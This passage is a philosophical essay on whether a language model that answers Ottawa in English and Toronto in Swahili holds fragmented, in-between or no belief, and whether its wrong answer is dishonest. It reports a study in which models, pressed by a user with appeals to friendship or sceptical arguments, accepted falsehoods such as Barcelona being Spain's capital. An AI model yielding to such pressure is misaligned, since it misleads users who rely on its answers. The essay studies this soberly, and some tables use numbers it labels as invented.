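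Egan replaces the single map with an atlas, a metaphor he takes from the philosopher Seth Yalcin. He rejects a single map that contains contradictions because Lewis didn't act like someone who thought Princeton was geometrically impossible. Lewis followed one sensible map on Nassau Street and a different sensible map by the railway. The model in the Canada example likewise names one capital in each language and never acts as if Canada had two.

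### Access tables

A theory that divides a person's beliefs into fragments can't predict what they will do unless it also specifies which fragment they will use in a given situation. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, specify this with an *access table*, which lists the information available to a person under each condition of asking. In their example, Jack can immediately give the apartment number of his neighbour Beatrice Ogden when asked about her by name, but he can't name her when asked who lives in 23-H. His table has one row for each kind of question, and only the row for questions that give her name contains the information that she lives in 23-H.

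Elga and Rayo also describe a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups, but confidently helps a sketch artist draw a fat man without a beard. A second witness might do the reverse. "Believes that the culprit had a beard and that he didn't" fits both witnesses, though they would do opposite things and their access tables differ. In the same way, "believes in both Ottawa and Toronto" would fit a model that is right in English and wrong in Swahili, and also a model with the opposite pattern.

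The conditions also matter to the mathematics, because without them a fragmented agent could look the same as a poorly informed one. Pillin (2026), in *Fragmented Justification*, points out that philosophers also use several credence functions to model someone who has too little information for a precise estimate.

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, put credences in the rows. Formally, the table is a function from each condition *c* to a probability function *P_c* over the ways the world might be. Each *P_c* has to be coherent, so its credences in rival capitals can't add up to more than 1, but different rows may disagree. The rational action in condition *c* is the one with the highest expected value by the credences of that row. In the simplest version, the expected value of an action *a* is

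EU_c(*a*) = Σ_w *P_c*(*w*) *U*(*a*, *w*),

where *w* runs over the ways the world might be and *U*(*a*, *w*) is how good it would be to do *a* if the world were that way. An agent whose table has only one row is the ordinary agent of decision theory.

### A table for Canada's capital

The two tables below use invented numbers to show possible credences for the model that answers Ottawa in English and Toronto in Swahili. Any credence not shown belongs to other cities.

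| Condition | Uneven-access table: Ottawa | Uneven-access table: Toronto | Separate-beliefs table: Ottawa | Separate-beliefs table: Toronto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English question, English answer | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Swahili question, Swahili answer | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Swahili question, English answer | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Swahili question, Swahili answer after reasoning in English | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

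Changing only the language of the answer makes little difference here, because Afolabi and colleagues found little effect when they tried it with Nigerian languages. The last row overstates the benefit of changing the language of thought, which closed only a small part of most gaps in Kang and Kim's experiments.

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer scores −1, and "I don't know" scores 0. Naming a city with credence *p* then has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. In English, naming Ottawa has an expected score of 0.90 in both tables. In Swahili, naming Toronto has an expected score of 0.70 in the separate-beliefs table and −0.20 in the uneven-access table. So if the separate-beliefs table is right, the model should name Toronto in Swahili even when it can decline. If the uneven-access table is right, it should say in Swahili that it doesn't know, and name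 Toronto only if the prompt forces it to choose. This assumes that the model declines whenever declining has the higher expected score, and many models answer anyway.

The last row works like a puzzle in Elga and Rayo's papers, in which people try to think of an English word that ends in "mt". Many people who can spell "dreamt" get stuck, though they would agree at once if someone suggested the word. Thinking of it lets them use information they already had for a new purpose. Similarly, when a model reasons in English, it may write "Ottawa" in its notes and can then use the name in its Swahili answer.

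In Elga and Rayo's theory, a logical insight spreads to every row of the table. In *Comments on Elga and Rayo*, Egan (2021) finds this far too demanding for people, and a model whose weights stay fixed between conversations cannot do it. However well the model reasons about Canada in one conversation, a Swahili question in the next starts from the same row as before.

### Whether the model believes it

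Even with a complete table, it is unclear whether the model believes that Ottawa is the capital. Lewis counts something as true according to a set of beliefs if it is true according to at least one fragment. By that rule, on both tables the model believes that Ottawa is the capital, and on the separate-beliefs table it also believes that Toronto is. Lewis accepts that a stricter notion is also useful, on which something must be true according to every fragment. By that rule, the model has no belief about which city is the capital.

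Elga and Rayo, borrowing from Schwitzgebel, suggest ascribing a belief when the table predicts enough of the behaviour that people ordinarily associate with it. They deny that a single row is sufficient. A model that names Ottawa as Canada's capital in 40 languages and Toronto in Swahili would easily count as believing that the capital is Ottawa. If the model named Ottawa only in English, whether it believed this would be much less clear.

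### What would decide between the two views

Each table above naturally fits the view it is named after but doesn't prove it. Elga and Rayo leave open what in the agent's mind links information to conditions. They repeat Rohit Parikh's analogy of a customer who wants a book quickly and doesn't care whether it comes from a warehouse or is printed on demand.

A model with a single stored fact could produce the separate-beliefs table. The name "Kanada" might fail to retrieve the fact about Ottawa, and a strong association between the country and its largest city could then produce a confident "Toronto". A model with separate stores could produce the uneven-access table if its Swahili store had nothing about Canada's capital, much like the models that Gaber and colleagues trained on invented facts. So choosing between the views requires facts that the tables leave out.

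One such fact is whether the rows draw on common storage. If they do, damaging the English fact should also lower the model's credence in Ottawa when the question is in Swahili. The test works only if the Swahili row already reflects some knowledge of Ottawa, and its credence of 0.30 in the uneven-access table may be little more than a guess.

Another question is whether the rows change together when the model learns something. Egan argues that a fragmented model of belief must also specify which evidence each fragment responds to. If every fragment took in all new evidence, the fragments would grow alike and the division would disappear. It would also be unclear how Lucille came to know Gretl's name for one purpose only. In language models, many edits made in one language don't carry over to another. This suggests that the languages update separately, though an edit may change only how the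 model retrieves a shared fact in that language.

The last is how the model behaves when both languages appear in one conversation. Suppose it treats the English and Swahili rows as independent evidence, multiplying the credences for each city and rescaling them to add up to 1. On the uneven-access table, the credence in Ottawa is then about 0.94, barely below the English figure, because the Swahili row adds little information. On the separate-beliefs table, it falls to about 0.78, and Toronto gets 0.21. Other ways of combining the rows would give different numbers, but a contrary Swahili belief should generally lower the credence in Ottawa more than missing information does.

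To run this test properly, researchers would have to keep "Ottawa" out of the conversation, since a model can copy a name it has just read. They could discuss Canada's geography in English before asking about the capital in Swahili, and use a conversation of the same length about Spain as a control.

### Counting fragments

An access table with enough rows can fit any set of inconsistent answers. Two languages, five wordings of a question and two directions of asking make 20 conditions, and a table with a row for each can match whatever the model does. Egan accepts that some pairing of information with situations will always fit the behaviour, and calls finding constraints that prevent this an urgent problem.

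Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, thinks the problem can't be solved. Suppose the theory is that people act on a belief whenever the fragment containing it is active. Norby understands a fragment to be active just when it guides behaviour, so the theory amounts to the claim that people act on a belief when they act on it. Psychologists could fill in the real conditions, such as how recently someone recalled a memory, but then the predictions would come entirely from their findings, and the word "fragment" would add nothing.

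Norby adds that a weaker claim, that believers act on their belief in some circumstances, is also true of people who play along. Someone may talk about "the man with the gold tooth" to keep a conversation going while knowing that the tooth isn't gold. A model that writes "Toronto" because the user assumed it, or because it is playing an ignorant character, also acts in some circumstances as if Toronto were the capital. Neither is a case of belief, so one row with Toronto in it is weak evidence of belief.

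This objection is weaker against language than against most other dividing lines. A researcher can identify the language of a question before seeing the answer, so a claim about the Swahili row can turn out false. The row also has to be coherent, so if it favours Toronto, it should also predict the model's Swahili answers about the parliament. Calling the row a fragment is useful only if it predicts answers like these, which weren't used to build the table.

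Elga and Rayo ask for rows fine enough to capture as much of the agent's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to give a reasonably systematic description. For language models, researchers could make this precise by building tables from some of the questions and wordings and testing how well they predict answers to the rest. A separate Swahili row belongs in the table if it improves those predictions, and it should be split by wording only if that improves them further. Two rows that always change together after training are probably one fragment.

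Philosophers also disagree about what a count of fragments means. Elga and Rayo distinguish a realist approach, where one table correctly describes the agent, from a modelling approach, where we judge a table by how useful it is. On the modelling approach, neither person is mistaken if an engineer who edits the model's stored facts might count a fragment for each language, while a teacher who uses the model only in English counts one.

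### Whether language is the right line

Norby's positive evidence comes from human memory. Someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may remember it on seeing "Sal". A cue that brings back one memory may not bring back another, even when the same memory system holds both. The division between available and unavailable memories therefore doesn't match the division between the memory systems psychologists have identified. Sok and colleagues found much the same in language models, where supplying the first token of an answer corrected many errors within a single language.

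The earlier experiments give several reasons to doubt that language is the main boundary. Reversing a question lowers recall within English, one of the tiny models shared years across languages but not cities, and edits transfer more easily between languages that share a script. The form of a name also seems to matter a great deal, since Liu and colleagues improved answers to questions in other languages by including the subject's English name.

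Researchers could separate the effect of the name from that of the language by asking the question in Swahili and in English, once with "Kanada" and once with "Canada" in each language. If the answer depends on the spelling rather than the language, the table should have rows for names. Rows for languages would then predict the answers well only because names usually change with the language.

Some theories of fragmentation would not separate beliefs by language. On Yalcin's theory, as Elga and Rayo describe it, beliefs are relative to questions, and a question is a way of dividing up the possibilities. "What is the capital of Canada?" and its Swahili translation divide the possibilities in the same way, into those where the capital is Ottawa, those where it is Toronto, and so on. They are therefore the same question, so the theory would have to be extended to allow a different belief in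 each language.

Even the language of the question would sometimes be too coarse a condition. Egan takes from Stalnaker the example of a chess player who plays expertly but gives others sincere, terrible advice. At the same moment, he relies on different information for playing and for talking. A model can likewise write "Ottawa" in its English reasoning and then "Toronto" in its Swahili answer. To represent that, the table must pair each situation with a kind of output.

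### Failures of processing

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* proposes that limited access to stored information comes from how a system processes it, without any division in the system's beliefs. It adapts Stalnaker's example of a machine with two parts, each of which checks whether a different number is odd or even. Together the parts carry the information whether the sum of the numbers is odd or even, but the machine can't act on it until someone adds a third part to compare their results. The missing part explains the failure, so there is no need to suppose that the machine's beliefs are divided.

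The paper applies this to Lewis, whose fragments are each supposed to be consistent and to contain whatever follows from them. The fragment with an east–west street parallel to the railway therefore includes the belief that the railway does not run north–south. But Lewis may never have drawn that conclusion, and so may never have acted on it in any situation. If so, the fragment includes a belief he did not have. A Swahili fragment has the same problem. If the model, answering in Swahili, names Toronto as the capital, accepts that the parliament sits in the capital, and then places the parliament in Ottawa, no single coherent row fits its answers. A defender of fragmentation would have to split Swahili again, which brings back the worry about adding rows.

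Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, calls fragmentation models a "crude simplification". People can often combine two or three facts but fail with seven or eight, and he knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for this. He thinks the general problem is retrieving information in the form a task needs from a store that holds it in many forms. Retrieval may fail because the conversion is too hard or because the store is badly indexed.

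Some of the evidence about language models seems better described as a failure to convert an answer into the output language than as fragmentation. Wang and colleagues found cases in which the correct city was the leading candidate in the middle layers but not in the last ones. If the model failed to convert the city's name into the output language, we need not suppose that it had different information in that language.

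The processing account is less convincing as a complete replacement for the fragmentation account. Stalnaker's machine can't use the missing information under any condition, whereas the model uses the fact about Ottawa whenever the question is in English. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* defines access relative to a condition and a purpose, so its account would also list what the model can do in English and in Swahili. The two accounts differ mainly over whether each entry in that list must be a coherent picture of the world, which researchers can test with related questions.

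### Egan's open problems

Fragmentation also raises unsettled questions about rationality. Judging an action by the row in force would make a confident "Toronto" in Swahili rational. Egan objects that people can go wrong by using the wrong information, like a parent who keeps working because a promise to collect the children from school didn't come to mind. By that standard, the model's Swahili answer is a failure even if it follows from the Swahili row.

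Fragmented beliefs can sometimes be better than unified ones. Egan points out that someone who forms some beliefs unreliably benefits from keeping them separate from the rest. If a model learned about Canada from a few poor Swahili texts, a division between languages would protect its English answers from them. It would also keep the English information from correcting the Swahili answers, which is a serious drawback when the English text is a much better source.

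Egan is least sure about how fragmented a single believer can be. He imagines a body that one agent controls by day and another by night, and doesn't know where to draw the line between that case and one divided agent. A model with two sets of information that never updated together and never combined in conversation would come close to being two believers. Models that reason in English about a Swahili question are far from that, because information from one language affects the answer in the other.

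### What would show the account to be wrong

The table with a row for each language is not justified if a simpler table explains the model's answers equally well. The closest alternative is a single set of credences for all languages, with more randomness in the answers in some of them. Piratla and colleagues found that most of the differences they studied in strong models fit that pattern, so a separate Swahili row adds nothing for those questions. A separate row could still be right for the other questions and for weaker models.

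On the remaining questions, the account would be wrong if rewording a question in Swahili changed the answers as much as switching between Swahili and English does, because there would be no stable set of Swahili answers. It would also be wrong if the Swahili answers about the capital, the parliament and the government didn't fit together. If the form of the name or the direction of the question predicted the answers better than the language did, the model's beliefs might still be fragmented, but not by language.

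## In-between belief and the view that there is no stable belief

An access table can list a model's answers about Canada's capital in every language, and people may still disagree about whether the model believes any of them. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, holds that a full description of this kind leaves nothing more to find out. On his account, to believe something is to match a pattern of dispositions well enough. He calls the state of people who match the pattern only in part *in-between believing*.

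A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, such as salt's tendency to dissolve in water. We associate a cluster of such tendencies with each belief. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge tends to say so when asked, to look there when they want a beer, to conclude that there is beer in the house, and to feel surprised if the fridge is empty. No single tendency is necessary or sufficient for having the belief. The more of them a person has, and the more central they are to the pattern, the more appropriate it is to say that they have the belief.

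Schwitzgebel's example is Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. At lunch with a friend she sincerely denies it, but when her son slouches home late with bloodshot eyes, she accuses him of it and sees through his denials. Schwitzgebel describes her as between believing and not believing that he smokes. If we said instead that her belief changes with the situation, we would still have to say what she believes while she is busy at work and not thinking about him. She is quite sure of one thing in some situations and quite sure of the opposite in others, which is different from having a middling confidence of 0.6. A model that confidently names Ottawa as Canada's capital in English and Toronto in Swahili resembles her, and we can also ask what it believes when nobody is using it.

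A plain yes or no can still be appropriate in an in-between case, and which one is right may depend on the intended use. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel describes a computer that is stable except just after printing. It is stable enough for his son to play games on during a flight, but not for a friend who wants to print her dissertation. Similarly, it may be fair to tell someone who will use a model in English that it knows the capital of Canada, but misleading to tell a Swahili newspaper the same thing.

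Schwitzgebel suggests that Kripke's Pierre may also be an in-between case. Unlike Kripke, he thinks a full list of the sentences Pierre accepts, together with Pierre's other tendencies, completely answers the question of what Pierre believes.

### Scoring the two languages

A man who believes he has beer may deny it because he is stingy, or may not answer because he doesn't understand his guest's language. Neither failure counts against his belief, because he would behave as expected in other circumstances. Llama 3 70B's misreading of "Dijon" in Hindi can be excused in the same way, but an answer of Toronto can't be if the model translates the Swahili question correctly.

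Someone might reply that Swahili is just a particular circumstance, and that the model behaves as expected once the user switches to English. Schwitzgebel asks how wide the range of exceptions is and how much they matter, but he offers no strict rule. The Swahili failures matter a great deal for a model that serves schools in Tanzania, but little for one that people use almost entirely in English.

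To illustrate the scoring, suppose researchers test four of the tendencies that go with believing that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, each ten times in each language. The scores below are invented.

| Tendency | Test | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating | Names Ottawa when asked for the capital | 10 | 0 |
| Inferring | Names the Ottawa River when asked which river runs past the capital | 10 | 6 |
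| Acting | Plans a trip to Ottawa when asked to arrange a visit to the capital | 9 | 5 |
| Correcting others | Objects when the user calls Toronto the capital | 8 | 1 |

The English column matches the belief that Canada's capital is Ottawa well. The Swahili column matches neither that belief nor the belief that the capital is Toronto, because the model answers "Toronto" and then often plans and infers as if the capital were Ottawa. If the Swahili scores for Ottawa were all 0 and the model's plans and inferences all fitted Toronto, the column would match the belief that the capital is Toronto, as the separate-beliefs view predicts. Schwitzgebel would probably still call the model as a whole an in-between case, because its English tendencies would fit Ottawa.

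The table has no row for surprise, although on Schwitzgebel's account belief also involves tendencies to have conscious experiences, and nobody knows how to test a model for those. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, which discusses robots and language models directly, Schwitzgebel argues that facts about belief depend only on actual and potential behaviour and experience, and on passing cognitive states that we ultimately understand in the same terms. If we go by behaviour, he suggests, language models may soon count as believers. He proposes the word "belief*" for belief without any commitment to consciousness, and expects that people will come to drop the asterisk. The table can therefore support claims about whether a model believes* that Ottawa is the capital. How the model stores the fact would matter only through its effects on what the model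 does.

### Whether degrees of belief are enough

Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, argues that ordinary degrees of belief can account for cases of in-between believing. A person can consistently be certain of something given one body of background information and certain of its opposite given another. Moving between situations changes which information they have in mind, and so changes their confidence.

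That explanation doesn't carry over directly to the model, because the language of a question isn't evidence about which city is Canada's capital. But Rowbottom also considers someone whose confidence changes with mood alone. He concludes that degrees of belief can respond to things that aren't evidence, and that in-between believing may just be having a degree of belief that is highly sensitive to context. If so, a model whose credence in Ottawa is 0.95 in English and 0.10 in Swahili is an in-between believer, and we don't seem to need Schwitzgebel's patterns to explain why.

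The scores above are hard to fit to two credences, however. If the model's credence in Ottawa is 0.10 whenever the question is in Swahili, it should not plan trips to Ottawa half the time. Rowbottom could assign separate credences to stating, inferring and planning, but each addition brings his account closer to the list of tendencies that Schwitzgebel recommends. Degrees of belief seem sufficient for a model whose Swahili behaviour is consistent across these tasks, but they seem clumsy otherwise.

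Rowbottom has a better argument against counting tendencies. Suppose a skater is sure the ice is dangerously thin but would enjoy seeing someone fall through it. He skates warily and shudders, but he doesn't warn anybody and doesn't object when others call the ice safe. He shows five of the nine tendencies on a list that Rowbottom takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, yet he fully believes the ice is thin. Schwitzgebel replies that the skater's malice excuses the missing tendencies. A similar excuse applies when a user has told a model to play an ignorant character and it answers Toronto.

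Rowbottom also asks how anyone can measure the proportion of tendencies a person has when the list may be endless. The table has a similar problem. Adding a row for picking Ottawa from a list of four cities would probably raise the Swahili total without any change in the model. Each row is informative, but the total depends on which tests the researchers chose.

### One label for different failures

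Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, think that Schwitzgebel's examples need different explanations. Someone who has half forgotten the name of an old university friend, Konstantin, can still recover it with effort or a hint, so the name is stored but hard to retrieve. Antonio feels sure in church that there is a higher power but argues like an agnostic in debates, and they attribute two contradictory beliefs to him. Ben reads that a bridge on his route is closed but drives to it the next morning, perhaps because he failed to use his new belief and fell back on habit.

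Each of these has a counterpart in the Canada case. On the uneven-access view, the model's difficulty retrieving "Ottawa" in Swahili is like trying to recall the half-forgotten name. On the separate-beliefs view, the model is like Antonio. The model might also write "Toronto" much as Ben drives to the bridge, because the best-known city is the usual continuation and the fact about Ottawa isn't used. Calling all three in-between belief hides a difference that matters to engineers, since each needs a different repair.

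Schwitzgebel doesn't think looking for stored beliefs would settle the matter. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, he says that explaining belief by internal representations commits us to too much about how minds are built and treats "a cartoon sketch of the mind" as real. One of his complaints is that it is unclear which representations have to play the causal role. Research on language models gives this complaint some support, because successfully editing a fact at one layer doesn't show that the model stores the fact there.

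Even so, Moore and Botterill's objection is stronger for models than for people. Nobody can take Antonio's mental state in church and put it into him during a debate, but researchers routinely do something like this to models. If a repair that adds no facts about Canada changes the Swahili answers to Ottawa, then the behaviour before the repair was in-between, and we also know why. Schwitzgebel can accept this explanation, since he offers his account as a supplement to theories of representation. But it is hard to maintain that there are "no further facts to report" when engineers can use further facts to decide what to do.

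### In-between belief and no belief

An in-between believer has part of the pattern of tendencies that goes with a belief, and other people can usually learn which part. For example, Schwitzgebel can no longer recite his old telephone number, but he can recall it with a prompt, and he expects that he will later only be able to pick it out from a list. He also imagines a more extreme case, in which someone's tendencies vary widely with no recognisable pattern. Talking about belief does not help describe that person.

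If a model has no belief about a country's capital, it should answer much as it does when asked about a country that doesn't exist. As a baseline, researchers could ask for the capital of an invented country in the same words and see how steady the answers are. Any steadiness there comes from the model's habits of answering, such as favouring a name that sounds like the country's.

The test uses ten English wordings of the question about Canada and a Swahili translation of each. Researchers ask every version ten times, each time in a new conversation and without answer options, and count it as correct if Ottawa is the most common answer.

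| Wordings correct in English | Wordings correct in Swahili | What it suggests | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | A fragment that follows language | Whether the Swahili answers come from a rival belief, a habit or a failure to reach Ottawa |
| 6 | 3 | A weak or mixed state | Whether language makes any difference |
| 5 | 5, mostly the same wordings | No stable belief | Whether the wordings mark fragments of their own |

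When the scores are 10 and 0, researchers can next check the wrong answers. If all ten wordings produce Toronto, the model may have a rival belief or a strong habit. Researchers can then ask about the river and the trip, because a habit of naming the largest city wouldn't necessarily affect those answers. If the ten wordings produce a mix of Toronto, Montreal, Vancouver and a few refusals, the model may be unable to retrieve the fact in Swahili.

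Ten wordings are too few for a result of 6 and 3 to show an advantage for English. If language made no difference, assigning the nine correct answers at random among the twenty versions would produce a gap of three or more about 37 percent of the time. With 100 wordings, 60 and 30 would be clear evidence of a difference, but would not show whether the model has a low credence in Ottawa or a firm grasp of it that only some wordings bring out. Scores for inferring and acting would help distinguish these, because a low credence should lower all of them.

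To tell whether answers follow wording or language, researchers can borrow a measure that Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, used on survey questions. The *mutual information* between the answer *R* and a feature of the prompt *X* is

*I*(*R*; *X*) = *H*(*R*) − *H*(*R* | *X*),

where *H*(*R*) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p* is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, and *H*(*R* | *X*) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know *X*. If a model is right every time in English and wrong every time in Swahili, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether an answer is right, and knowing the language removes all of it. If the six and three correct wordings stand for single answers, knowing the language removes about 0.07 bits. If the same five wordings succeed in both languages, the language removes nothing and the wording removes the whole bit.

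Asking each version only once would bias this comparison. If every answer were a coin toss between Ottawa and Toronto, knowing the wording would seem to remove nearly half a bit of uncertainty about the answer, because the English and Swahili tosses for each wording would agree half the time by chance. With ten answers to each version, the bias shrinks to about 0.03 bits.

Researchers should also repeat the whole test. If the same five wordings fail again, the model has steady tendencies that depend on phrasing, perhaps because those wordings reverse the question. In that case, an in-between state describes the model better than no belief does. If different wordings fail each time, the view that there is no stable belief fits. Either way, a model that names Ottawa half the time has some information about the capital.

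### Stability among other beliefs

Answers can also be stable or unstable relative to the other things a model accepts. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, September 2026) proposes a way to measure this. If a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief about Oslo is more fragile than its belief about Paris.

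They train a probe to sort statements into true, false and neither. The model believes a statement if the probe calls it true, and doesn't reject it if the probe calls it true or neither. For a believed statement *P*, they take each other statement *x* that the model doesn't reject and probe the sentence "Given *x*, *P*". The stability of *P* is

γ(*P*) = (number of *x* for which Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t*) / (number of *x*),

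where *t* is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that the model believes. If a model doesn't reject 200 other statements, and its belief about Ottawa stays above *t* given 180 of them, γ is 0.9. Because the probe has three categories, *t* can be as low as a third, so the measure can count fairly weak support as belief.

Dies and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Average stability was typically 0.88 for statements about where cities are, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medical uses of drugs. The probability of a statement taken alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability. They paired beliefs of equal probability but unequal stability and had a simulated user challenge each one three times. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's support for the less stable beliefs changed more on average.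 The evidence for most individual combinations is weak, because the 95 percent interval for the difference was entirely above zero in 11, entirely below it in one, and included zero in 24.

The stability scores depend on how the conditional probabilities are estimated. A second method put most scores close to 1, though it ranked the beliefs similarly. Dies and colleagues also point out that high stability is no sign of truth, because a false belief can remain probable given everything else the model accepts.

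They didn't compare languages, but their measure would suit the Canada case. Researchers could calculate how stable the Swahili sentence about Toronto is among the other Swahili statements that the model doesn't reject. A high score would support the view that the model has a separate Swahili belief, and a low one would suggest that the answer doesn't reflect a stable belief. They could also use the English sentence about Ottawa as *x*. If support for Toronto in Swahili then fell sharply, information from English would be reaching the Swahili belief.

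### Stability under pressure

*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tested whether models hold on to well-established claims when a user disputes them without offering evidence. The claims were that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution and the Moon landings are real, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. The study tested eight models in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, with up to 20 turns of pressure per conversation. In some turns the user appealed to friendship and trust, and in others the user argued that a model can't be certain of anything it has only learned from training text.

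Every model gave up or suspended at least some of its claims. Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the user insisted that friends should trust each other. Some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted appeals to friendship but gave way to sceptical arguments. A person might concede that they can't answer such an argument and still maintain that Madrid is the capital. None of the models did that when they gave way, although the team didn't test people for comparison.

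These results show that a model can give up the claim, but not how often it does. Sokol and colleagues recorded a failure at a given turn if the model accepted the falsehood or suspended judgement in any of five runs. They left out answers that the model openly framed as hypothetical, but a model may also play along without saying so.

These results mainly bear on how to test for belief in the Canada case. If a strong model can be argued out of answering "Madrid" in English, then a model that abandons "Ottawa" under pressure in Swahili may still have had the belief. The team's conversations were all in English, so a useful follow-up would run the same script in both languages and compare how many turns the model takes to change its answer. Resistance to pressure is also just one part of Schwitzgebel's pattern, closest to the row for correcting others. A model could answer "Ottawa" to all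 ten wordings of the question and still change its answer by the twentieth turn of a conversation.

### Questions with no true answer

If a model names Ottawa as Canada's capital in one language and Toronto in another, at least one answer is wrong. Questions about values have no agreed correct answer, so a model that answers them differently in German and Czech may not be mistaken in either. The uneven-access view doesn't easily apply to these questions, because there is no fact for the model to access. The model may have one set of values, a set for each language, or no settled values.

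Labat and colleagues asked language models 24 questions from the European Values Study, a large international survey, in eight languages, using the survey's own human translations. They varied the order of the options, the symbols that marked them and the last character of the prompt, which made 5,760 versions of each question. Of more than 30 models, only seven chose the same option often enough on a first set of ten questions to study further. Even the most consistent, Llama 3.1 70B, gave its most common answer only 59 percent of the time on average, against 20 percent for random choice. For most of the models, the no-stable-belief view is therefore the natural reading even without comparing languages.

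Among the seven steadier models, language affected the answers more than any trivial change to the prompt did. In Llama 3.1 70B, the mutual information between answer and language was 0.187 bits, slightly below the 0.211 bits between answer and option order. But there are 120 possible orders and only eight languages, so order is more likely to look informative. After Labat and colleagues adjusted for this, mutual information was higher for language than for order in all seven models.

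The effect depended heavily on the question. In all eight languages, all seven models rejected favouring men over women for jobs. When asked whether work should come before spare time, Llama most often agreed in two languages, disagreed in three and was neutral in three. The questions with the most consistent answers across languages tended to be about discrimination or the environment, and Labat and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the models to give particular answers to these. If so, a model can give the same answer in eight languages because of this later training, without drawing on one shared value.

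The survey has only one official wording in each language, so the study couldn't test rewordings. A difference between the German and Czech answers might come from the language or from the translators' phrasing. Such answers also shift within a single language. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models moved towards moral relativism and determinism when a survey followed a long dialogue, and that the dialogue moved more positions than the opening instructions did alone. To claim that a model has German values and Czech values, researchers would have to show that its answers differ more between the two languages than between wordings and between conversations within each language.

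## Whether the wrong answer is dishonest

A model that names Ottawa as Canada's capital in English and Toronto in Swahili gives its Swahili users false information. A user who learns that it answers correctly in English might feel lied to. Whether the model lied depends partly on what it believes, on which the four readings differ, and partly on what counts as lying.

### Falsehood, lying and lesser faults

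A *falsehood* is a statement that isn't true, whatever the speaker thinks. "Toronto is the capital of Canada" is a falsehood even when a child repeats it from a book and believes it.

*Lying* is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* reports that no definition is universally accepted, and finds numerous problems with the dictionary's, which is making a false statement with the intention to deceive. Suppose a man wrongly believes that Toronto is Canada's capital and tells tourists so, hoping they will take him for a Canadian. His statement is false and he means to deceive them about his nationality, but he isn't lying about the capital, because he believes what he says. Philosophers therefore usually define a lie by the speaker's belief. The standard definition, as *Lying and Deception* gives it, is a statement that the speaker believes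 to be false and makes in order to deceive.

Deception is broader than lying, because people can deceive without saying anything false, for example by leaving a light on so that burglars think someone is at home. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about whether keeping someone from a true belief counts as deception, or whether deception requires giving them a false one.

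*Overclaiming* is stating something with more confidence than the speaker has or has grounds for. The statement may be true, and the speaker may half believe it. *Lack of candour* is failing to volunteer something the listener would want to know, such as that the speaker is unsure. For example, a witness who answers every question truthfully but never mentions the second gunman lacks candour, though they have not lied.

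### The argument for dishonesty

The case against the model goes like this:

1. The model believes that the capital of Canada is Ottawa.
2. In Swahili, it says that the capital is Toronto.
3. Anyone who says something they disbelieve is being dishonest.
4. So the Swahili answer is dishonest.

On the uneven-access view, the model believes that Ottawa is the capital of Canada but writes "Toronto." The argument that this is dishonest is weakest where it assumes that saying what one disbelieves is always dishonest. People also say things they disbelieve by mistake. A driver who knows the way may say "left" while pointing right, and nobody accuses her of lying.

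The separate-beliefs view gives a different reason to reject the same claim. Kripke's Pierre believes, through French, that London is pretty, and says in English that it isn't. His English statement conflicts with one of his beliefs, but he is sincere. A model that separately believes, through Swahili, that the answer is Toronto would be sincere in the same way, even though it is wrong.

On the no-stable-belief view and the nothing-known reading, the argument fails sooner, because the model doesn't believe that the capital is Ottawa. Oddly, the nothing-known reading also makes the correct English answer no more honest than the wrong Swahili one, since both are guesses that the model states as fact.

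Someone could repair the argument by saying that it is dishonest to *knowingly* say what one disbelieves, but they would then have to show that the model knew "Toronto" was wrong when it wrote it. The best candidates are cases like the one Wang and colleagues found in Llama 2, where the English name of the right city ranked first in the middle layers before the wrong name replaced it. But the researchers recovered some lost answers by bypassing the last layers with a shortcut that contained none of the missing facts, which suggests that the output stage was faulty. A plain question about a capital city also gives the model no reason to hide "Ottawa" from Swahili speakers.

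### Whether lying needs intent

The standard definition of lying requires an intention to deceive, which is hard to attribute to a program, and it might seem that the model escapes the charge only for that reason. Some philosophers drop this condition. Krstić (2021) describes a murderer, Tony, who is hiding in Pinocchio's house when the police knock and ask whether he is there. Pinocchio wants to give Tony away but is afraid of him. The police know that Pinocchio's nose grows when he forms the intention to lie, and Tony doesn't. So Pinocchio tells them that Tony definitely isn't there, and they can tell from his nose that he is lying. Krstić counts lies of this kind as genuine, even though the speaker doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

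Even if he is right, the argument against the model is not much stronger. Pinocchio knows that his statement is false and chooses it for that reason. A definition that drops the intent to deceive still requires speakers to believe that their statement is false, and on most of the readings the model has no such belief. On the uneven-access view it may have one, but only in the way that the driver who says "left" does.

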